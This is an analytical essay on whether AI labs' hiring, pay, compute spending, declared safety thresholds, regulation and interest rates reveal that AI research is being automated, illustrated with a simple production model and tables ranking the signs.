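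Outside estimates of Anthropic's recent headcount conflict. The Information's organisation chart put Anthropic at around 3,000 employees in May 2026, while Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* put it at 4,747 in June. Compared with the September figure, the first estimate suggests that hiring surged and the second that it slowed.

Pay per person has probably risen since 2025. Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, 5.9 times as much as a year earlier. Its headcount grew only 5.6-fold over the longer period since the end of 2024, so the cost per person must have risen. With an average of 3,000 to 5,000 employees, Anthropic spent $1.3 million to $2.1 million per person at an annual rate.

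But $1.9 billion of the increase was stock-based compensation, and only $510 million was cash. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra's profile of the company (2026), so some of the extra cost may come from a higher share price. Competition for well-known people has continued. CRN's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (2026) lists Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, among the year's recruits.

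AI labs spend more on computing than on staff. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, 2.8 times its personnel bill, although that total includes the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI gives separate figures for research computing at two Chinese developers. MiniMax spent $142 million on it in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with $48 million on staff, and Z.ai spent $183 million in the first half of that year, compared with $72 million on staff.

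Most jobs that labs advertise are not in research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the openings listed in early March.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 12 percent | 7 percent |
| Sales and related work | 31 percent | 28 percent |
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17 percent | 18 percent |

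Roughly 50 of OpenAI's 700 or so job openings were in research. The total is inferred from its 21 openings in chip development, which made up 3 percent of the list. Technical jobs that help customers adopt AI grew fastest, with their share at Anthropic rising from 5 to 11 percent. Headlines about labs hiring thousands of people therefore reveal little about whether they need more researchers.

Anthropic also seems to prefer experienced engineers. BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires* analysed 1,680 Anthropic engineers and found a median of 12.2 years' experience, with few junior hires. This is weak evidence that AI is doing junior work under the direction of senior staff, because a company building large computing systems in a hurry might prefer experienced people anyway.

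### Two ways AI could change a researcher's value

A small model shows when AI should raise researchers' pay and when it should lower it. Suppose

research output = √(labour × compute)

which is the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal exponents. A lab starts with 100 researchers and 100 units of compute, so its output is 100. If labs compete for staff, pay should roughly follow the output that one more researcher adds.

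AI could raise a lab's effective labour from 100 researchers to 400 by making each researcher four times as effective, including anyone the lab hires later. It could instead reach 400 by supplying 300 AI researchers, each a perfect substitute for a person, whose number doesn't change when the lab hires somebody.

| | No AI | AI makes each researcher four times as effective | AI adds 300 substitutes |
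|---|---|---|---|
| Effective labour | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Research output | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Output added by one more researcher | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Output added by one more unit of compute | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Output if all the people left | 0 | 0 | 173 |

The lab doubles its output in both cases, but a researcher's marginal value doubles when AI helps people and halves when AI competes with them. Compute also becomes twice as valuable in both, so an outsider could not tell the two cases apart from the lab's faster progress or its spending on chips.

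A lab with strong partial automation should therefore expect pay to rise. In the model, an extra researcher becomes 1.6 times as valuable as before if researcher uplift is 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic), and 3.2 times as valuable if uplift is 10 (Cotra's estimate). High pay doesn't rule out large gains from AI, because AI can make researchers more valuable as well as compete with them.

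The result doesn't depend on the exponents being equal. Under this kind of formula, if a lab pays for labour and compute according to their value, each one's share of spending equals its exponent. MiniMax spent 25 percent of its staff and research-computing costs on staff, and Z.ai spent 28 percent, which suggests a labour exponent of about 0.27. This estimate is crude because some of those staff don't do research and some of that computing goes into full training runs instead of experiments. With an exponent of 0.27, the fourfold gain in effectiveness makes an extra researcher about 1.45 times as valuable, and adding the substitutes cuts an extra researcher's value to about 0.36 times its original level.

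A severe shortage of chips could reverse the first result. If labour and compute combine as in Amdahl's law, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, making every researcher four times as effective lowers the value of an extra one by 36 percent, because the lab has more ideas than it can test and another person adds less. Rising pay is therefore some evidence against a shortage this severe, provided nothing else is pushing pay up.

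#### How much substitution high pay rules out

Adding compute can hide the substitution of AI for human researchers. Suppose the lab with 300 AI researchers also quadruples its compute, the kind of response Tadepalli expects. An extra person then adds 0.5, as much as before AI arrived. Pay would stay the same even though AI supplied three quarters of the labour.

A growing market could also keep researchers' salaries up. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, so a given improvement to its models is probably worth far more than it used to be. Suppose a lab had 99 AI substitutes for each person and no extra compute. One more researcher would add only a tenth as much output as before, but if each unit of output had become ten times as valuable, the lab could still justify the old salary.

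However, the cost of running AI limits pay no matter how much the market grows, because no lab should pay a person more than the same work would cost from an AI. That limit could be high at first. An AI researcher that used 50 chips around the clock, at a hypothetical price of $3 per chip per hour, would cost about $1.3 million a year, as much as the lower estimate of what an average Anthropic employee costs. Pay would fall once the AI became much cheaper than that.

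High pay is therefore good evidence that labs don't yet have cheap AI that can do nearly everything a researcher does, but poor evidence against AI that does most of the research with people directing it.

Continued hiring also doesn't show that labs are far from an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that a lab would keep over its human engineers if it had to choose. In the example with 300 substitutes, the lab would lose half of its output without AI but only 13 percent without people, so it would keep the AI. Since the lab can keep both, it may still find another researcher worth hiring.

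### Other reasons for high pay

Researchers are also valuable because they decide how to use expensive chips. Someone who makes a $1 billion training run 10 percent more efficient saves $100 million, whether or not AI wrote the code. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about $1.9 million per employee in the third quarter of 2026. As these budgets grow, a small difference in judgement between two candidates can justify a large difference in pay.

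Staff who change employers also take knowledge with them. A researcher who has seen which experiments failed at a rival can save a new employer months of work, and a better coding model can't supply that information. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that the company values such knowledge highly. Labs therefore have a reason to pay far more for experienced researchers than for talented newcomers.

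Rivalry can push pay higher still. Hiring a researcher from OpenAI helps Meta and also sets OpenAI back. If Meta cares about its position relative to OpenAI, it may offer more than the researcher would add to its own output, and OpenAI may match the offer for the same reason. A small group of people can therefore earn very high pay whether or not AI research is being automated.

All three explanations fit the 2025 offers at least as well as the idea that AI was making researchers more productive. The models available then were much weaker than those of late 2026, and in METR's trial early that year, AI slowed experienced programmers down. Meta's offers are therefore a poor test of claims about automation in 2026 or 2027.

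### What managers expect

Hiring depends on both what AI does now and what managers think it will do. In February 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying that Anthropic was still hiring developers because somebody has to instruct the models, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build. That month's hiring was not due to a lack of AI-written code, since ITPro reports that Mike Krieger, another Anthropic executive, said Claude was writing effectively 100 percent of the code for most of the company's products.

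A lab can also hire people for jobs it expects AI to take over later. If managers think AI will lead their research by 2028, they still need researchers in 2027, and someone who can bring that date forward by a month could be worth more to them than in an ordinary year. A multi-year package doesn't commit the lab to paying its full value, because shares usually vest only while the employee stays. A signing bonus paid on the first day is a stronger sign that the lab values what the person can do soon, but it reveals little about how long the lab expects to need them.

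Anthropic's statements show that its managers see no contradiction between hiring and automation. Cotra quotes the company's share-sale filing, in which Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. By then, the company had more than five times as many employees as at the end of 2024. The statements are not neutral forecasts, because the filing has to disclose risks and attract buyers, but they count against the idea that labs hire because they privately expect automation to fail.

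Spending commitments are a better guide to expectations because they are costly to get wrong. Sacra reports that Anthropic had about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. The amount due in those 12 months is 11 times the annual rate of its personnel spending in the first half of the year. Staff costs will grow too, and much of the computing power will serve customers, but the company clearly plans to add chips much faster than it has been adding people. In the model, that raises the value of each researcher unless AI supplies most of the extra labour.

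### Which hiring pattern would be telling

If a lab hired fewer researchers while its research budget kept rising, that would be much better evidence that AI was substituting for researchers than any level of pay. A lab that was short of money would cut both hiring and the budget. If AI were only making researchers more effective, the lab would have good reason to hire more of them as its supply of chips grew. Hiring fewer people to direct a growing number of experiments makes most sense if AI has taken over some of the directing.

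The number of research hires matters here, and research's share of openings can be a misleading guide to it. Among the Anthropic openings that Denain and Hutcheson classified, the share outside sales fell from 83 percent in March 2025 to 69 percent in March 2026. Revelio Labs counted 95 percent more Anthropic postings in 2026 than in 2025. If the classified openings grew as much, the number outside sales would have risen by about 60 percent even as the share fell. Denain and Hutcheson caution that one posting can lead to ten hires or none, so the best measure would be the number of people working on research.

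Pay would help distinguish the possible causes. If AI were replacing most researchers but a few still knew valuable secrets or directed the largest training runs, offers to newcomers should fall while those few stayed highly paid. If AI were replacing those few as well, their pay should eventually fall too. A drop at one company could come from a failed project or a reorganisation, as at Meta in 2025, so the same pattern at several labs would be stronger evidence.

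Continued hiring could also show that the sceptics are right. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. If a lab announced one, had enough chips to run thousands of copies for less than a researcher's salary each, and was still doubling its human research staff a year later, the AI probably still could not do an important part of the job. Secrets and rivalry might explain a few expensive recruits, but not hiring on that scale.

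## Signs of internal acceleration that outsiders could observe

Faster research would leave signs beyond hiring. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research, and with what effects, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI. They recommend using several together because any one can change for reasons unrelated to automation. The table combines some of their measures with signs from a lab's releases.

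| Sign | Who can see it | How early it appears | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research tasks done without human direction | The lab, and others if it publishes the figure | Before better models exist | Looser approval rules, or a flood of trivial tasks |
| Share of computing power used by internal agents | The lab, with rough outside estimates | Before better models exist | Agents doing office work or monitoring other agents |
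| Capability per unit of training compute | The lab, with rough outside estimates | When the next models finish training | Copying from stronger models, or tuning to benchmarks |
| Gap between internal and released models | The lab and evaluators it invites | Months before release | Longer safety tests, or too few chips to serve customers |
| Release frequency | Anyone | After the research has paid off | Competition, or smaller updates |

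### Capability per unit of training compute

Chan and colleagues would track how much less compute a lab needs each year to reach the same score. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate of progress, two normal years of growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold. If training compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient.

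Outsiders could probably tell a 27-fold gain from a threefold one, even with poor data. A smaller acceleration would be harder to detect. At 1.3 times the normal pace, which METR would not find surprising for Anthropic, efficiency would rise about 5.8-fold. Labs rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. A constant error in these estimates would cancel out in year-to-year comparisons, but a growing error would hide an acceleration.

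A lab can also get a high score with little compute by training a small model on the answers of a larger one, without discovering a better algorithm. Even if algorithms are improving faster, the measure doesn't show whether the cause is AI or more chips for experiments. Tadepalli suspects that more chips are the cause at Anthropic.

### Internal agents and unsupervised work

AI agents use computing power while they do research, so their share of a lab's total should rise before the research produces a better model. Anthropic has proposed that labs report how they allocate computing power, how much of their AI research AI does, and how well people oversee the agents. It has also published a snapshot of its own figures.

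Total agent use is hard to interpret because some agents do work unrelated to research. Anthropic also plans to have AI analyse logs of all its critical development work once its safety threshold is met, which would use more chips without speeding up research.

Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking the share of research spending that goes to compute. But compute already made up about three quarters of research spending at MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025, and labs' budgets were shifting towards it well before AI could do much research. A high or slowly rising share is therefore weak evidence of automation, and a sudden change in the trend would be more informative.

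The share of tasks that AI does alone is more direct evidence, but it depends on how the lab counts tasks. Suppose agents working alone complete 900 small fixes that would each have taken a person an hour, while researchers direct 100 projects of 100 hours each. AI has done 90 percent of the tasks alone but only about 8 percent of the work. Labs could avoid this problem by weighting each task by the hours it used to take.

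Chan and colleagues want labs to record which actions AI may take without a person's approval. These permission lists would be harder to inflate. A lab that let agents start large training runs on their own would be trusting them with expensive decisions, although it might just be careless.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that Chan and colleagues don't say what values would indicate too much risk. Anthropic has published several measures of this kind, also without saying what values would trigger limits. The lack of thresholds is a serious problem for regulators, but forecasters can still learn from the trends.

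### Why public models can understate progress

The trend in a lab's public models has the same slope as its internal trend unless the delay between internal use and release changes. If the lab always releases its models two months after its staff start using them, the public trend is just two months late.

Changes in the delay before release can hide or exaggerate a lab's acceleration. Suppose a lab's models gain 29 points a year on a capabilities index, roughly Anthropic's pace since October 2025, compared with 15.5 points before. If the delay grows from two months to six over one year, the public sees only eight months of progress in that year, or about 19 points, and the lab seems to have sped up by a factor of 1.25 instead of 1.9. A lab still gaining 15.5 points a year that cut its delay from six months to two would release 16 months of progress in a year, and would seem a third faster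 than it was.

At Anthropic, including unreleased models in the analysis raised the estimated acceleration only slightly, but made it look like a lasting change rather than a single jump at Mythos. A single jump would give little reason to expect faster progress next year.

Releasing a model doesn't fully close the gap, because a lab can run it with far more computing power than its customers can afford, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean faster research, either. The export-control order on Fable 5, for example, widened the gap for unrelated reasons.

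Release frequency is an even weaker sign of acceleration. A lab can release more often by splitting the same progress into smaller steps, as Google may have done when it released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. If a lab kept its best models for its own research, releases could become less frequent just as progress sped up.

### What the companies have promised to declare

A lab's own declaration could come earlier than any public trend. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated research that the company can meet in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has to satisfy several conditions:

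- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI.
- That pace is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Readers could have taken an earlier version of the policy to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1, in April 2026. Under Greenblatt's formula, the clarified definition differs greatly from a doubling of productivity.

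On 2 November, Anthropic warned in an amendment to its share-sale filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that meeting the threshold might be imminent. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a second amendment on 10 November. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. On 9 November, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

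The declaration gives outsiders an early warning that they can't check. Anthropic didn't name the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them, and it redacted forecasts of this kind from METR's assessment. Zinner found no separate announcement, so the public had to find the news in a revised paragraph of a financial filing.

Even the company may not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. It warned investors of this possibility in October and added in November that it had already happened. People with access to the data can also disagree. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

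Other labs use different thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a "High" level for AI that helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

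A lab that had doubled its rate of progress could meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's, which is a fivefold pace. Google's threshold leaves more room for judgement because it doesn't define "substantially". Silence from OpenAI or Google is only weak evidence that their progress has not doubled.

### What the law requires about internal models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through the state's public records law. The more detailed public report on each model is due only when the developer makes the model available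 to others.

The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan says that Anthropic used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. As algorithms improve, a lab could automate much of its research with a model that falls outside the definition.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models have to assess risks throughout development, and the capabilities they have to consider include the ability to automate AI research. They also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. Developers send these assessments and estimates to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries. The Act mainly covers models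 that companies put on the EU market, so its requirements may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

Neither SB 53 nor the code requires a lab to report how fast its research is moving. Anthropic goes further in some respects. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models, and its policy calls for an outside expert to review such reports once the automated-research threshold is met. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect measures such as the distribution of compute, and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. These totals would protect each company's secrets but could hide an acceleration at a single lab.

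### Revenue and interest rates

Outsiders can follow revenue more easily than research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But he notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of revenue rises. If two companies start with equal revenue and one grows 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold, their combined revenue grows 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, although neither company has sped up.

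Interest rates might reveal what investors expect before AI changes output. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2024), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. With less saving, borrowers have to offer higher rates. In a simple version of the standard model,

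real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1 and impatience is 1 percent, expected growth of 2 percent a year gives a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent.

Long-term interest rates respond much less when transformation is only a possibility. Suppose investors assign a probability p to people being either dead or so rich that repayment is worth almost nothing to them by the time a 30-year bond matures. The bond's price falls by the fraction p, and its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30. A 10 percent chance adds only 0.35 percentage points, a 25 percent chance about 1 point, and a 50 percent chance 2.3 points.

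The real yield on 30-year US government bonds was about 1.5 percent in January 2023, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first argued that low rates counted against transformative AI arriving soon. By late 2025 it was about 2.5 percent. If AI explained the whole increase, investors would have raised their probability of such a transformation by roughly 25 percentage points. But government deficits, tighter monetary policy and AI companies' borrowing to build data centres can also raise real yields. The yields therefore suggest that most investors are not confident of a transformation, though they may consider it possible.

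Critics reply that investors may not have thought about transformative AI, and that a trader who expects extinction has little to gain from being right. Chow and his co-authors answer that such a trader could profit earlier, when other investors changed their minds and bond prices fell. Another objection is that people might save more if they feared losing their jobs, which would push interest rates down.

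*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term bond yields fell on average after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. In the standard economic model, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or of extreme outcomes. It could also mean that the economic model leaves out something important, such as saving out of fear. Few releases from that period had much to do with automated research, so the result is weak evidence about how markets would react to it.

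### Which signs separate the positions

The table ranks the signs by how differently they should behave under each view.

| Rank and sign | AI research speeds up first | Broad economic gains come first | Change stays gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability per unit of training compute | Gains accelerate while most jobs are unchanged | Gains accelerate only after AI has spread | Gains stay near their old pace |
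| 2. Share of research work done without direction | Nears 100 percent before other work does | Rises along with other work | Stalls where judgement is needed |
| 3. Gap between internal and released models | Widens | Stays small, because labs sell their best models | Stays small |
| 4. Share of compute used by internal agents | Rises quickly | Customers use most of the new chips | Rises slowly |
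| 5. Real interest rates | Rise | Rise | Stay ordinary |
| 6. AI revenue | Rises, unless labs hold models back | Rises quickly | Rises, then slows |
| 7. Release frequency | Could rise or fall | Could rise or fall | Could rise or fall |

Capability per unit of training compute is a better sign of acceleration than the amount of work AI does unsupervised, because Google has shown that AI can write most of a lab's code without making its models improve noticeably faster. But the two signs are most useful together. If efficiency gains sped up while people still directed nearly all of the research, more chips or a lucky discovery would be a likely cause. If efficiency gains and unsupervised work both rose sharply for a year while experiment compute grew at its usual rate, the change would be hard to explain unless AI was speeding up the research.

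Interest rates rank low because they would rise whether automated AI research or broad economic gains came first. They are better for testing whether investors expect a transformation at all, and comparing yields across maturities could suggest when they expect it. The same 10 percent chance of transformation that adds 0.35 percentage points to a 30-year yield would add about 1 point to a 10-year yield if investors expected it within ten years.
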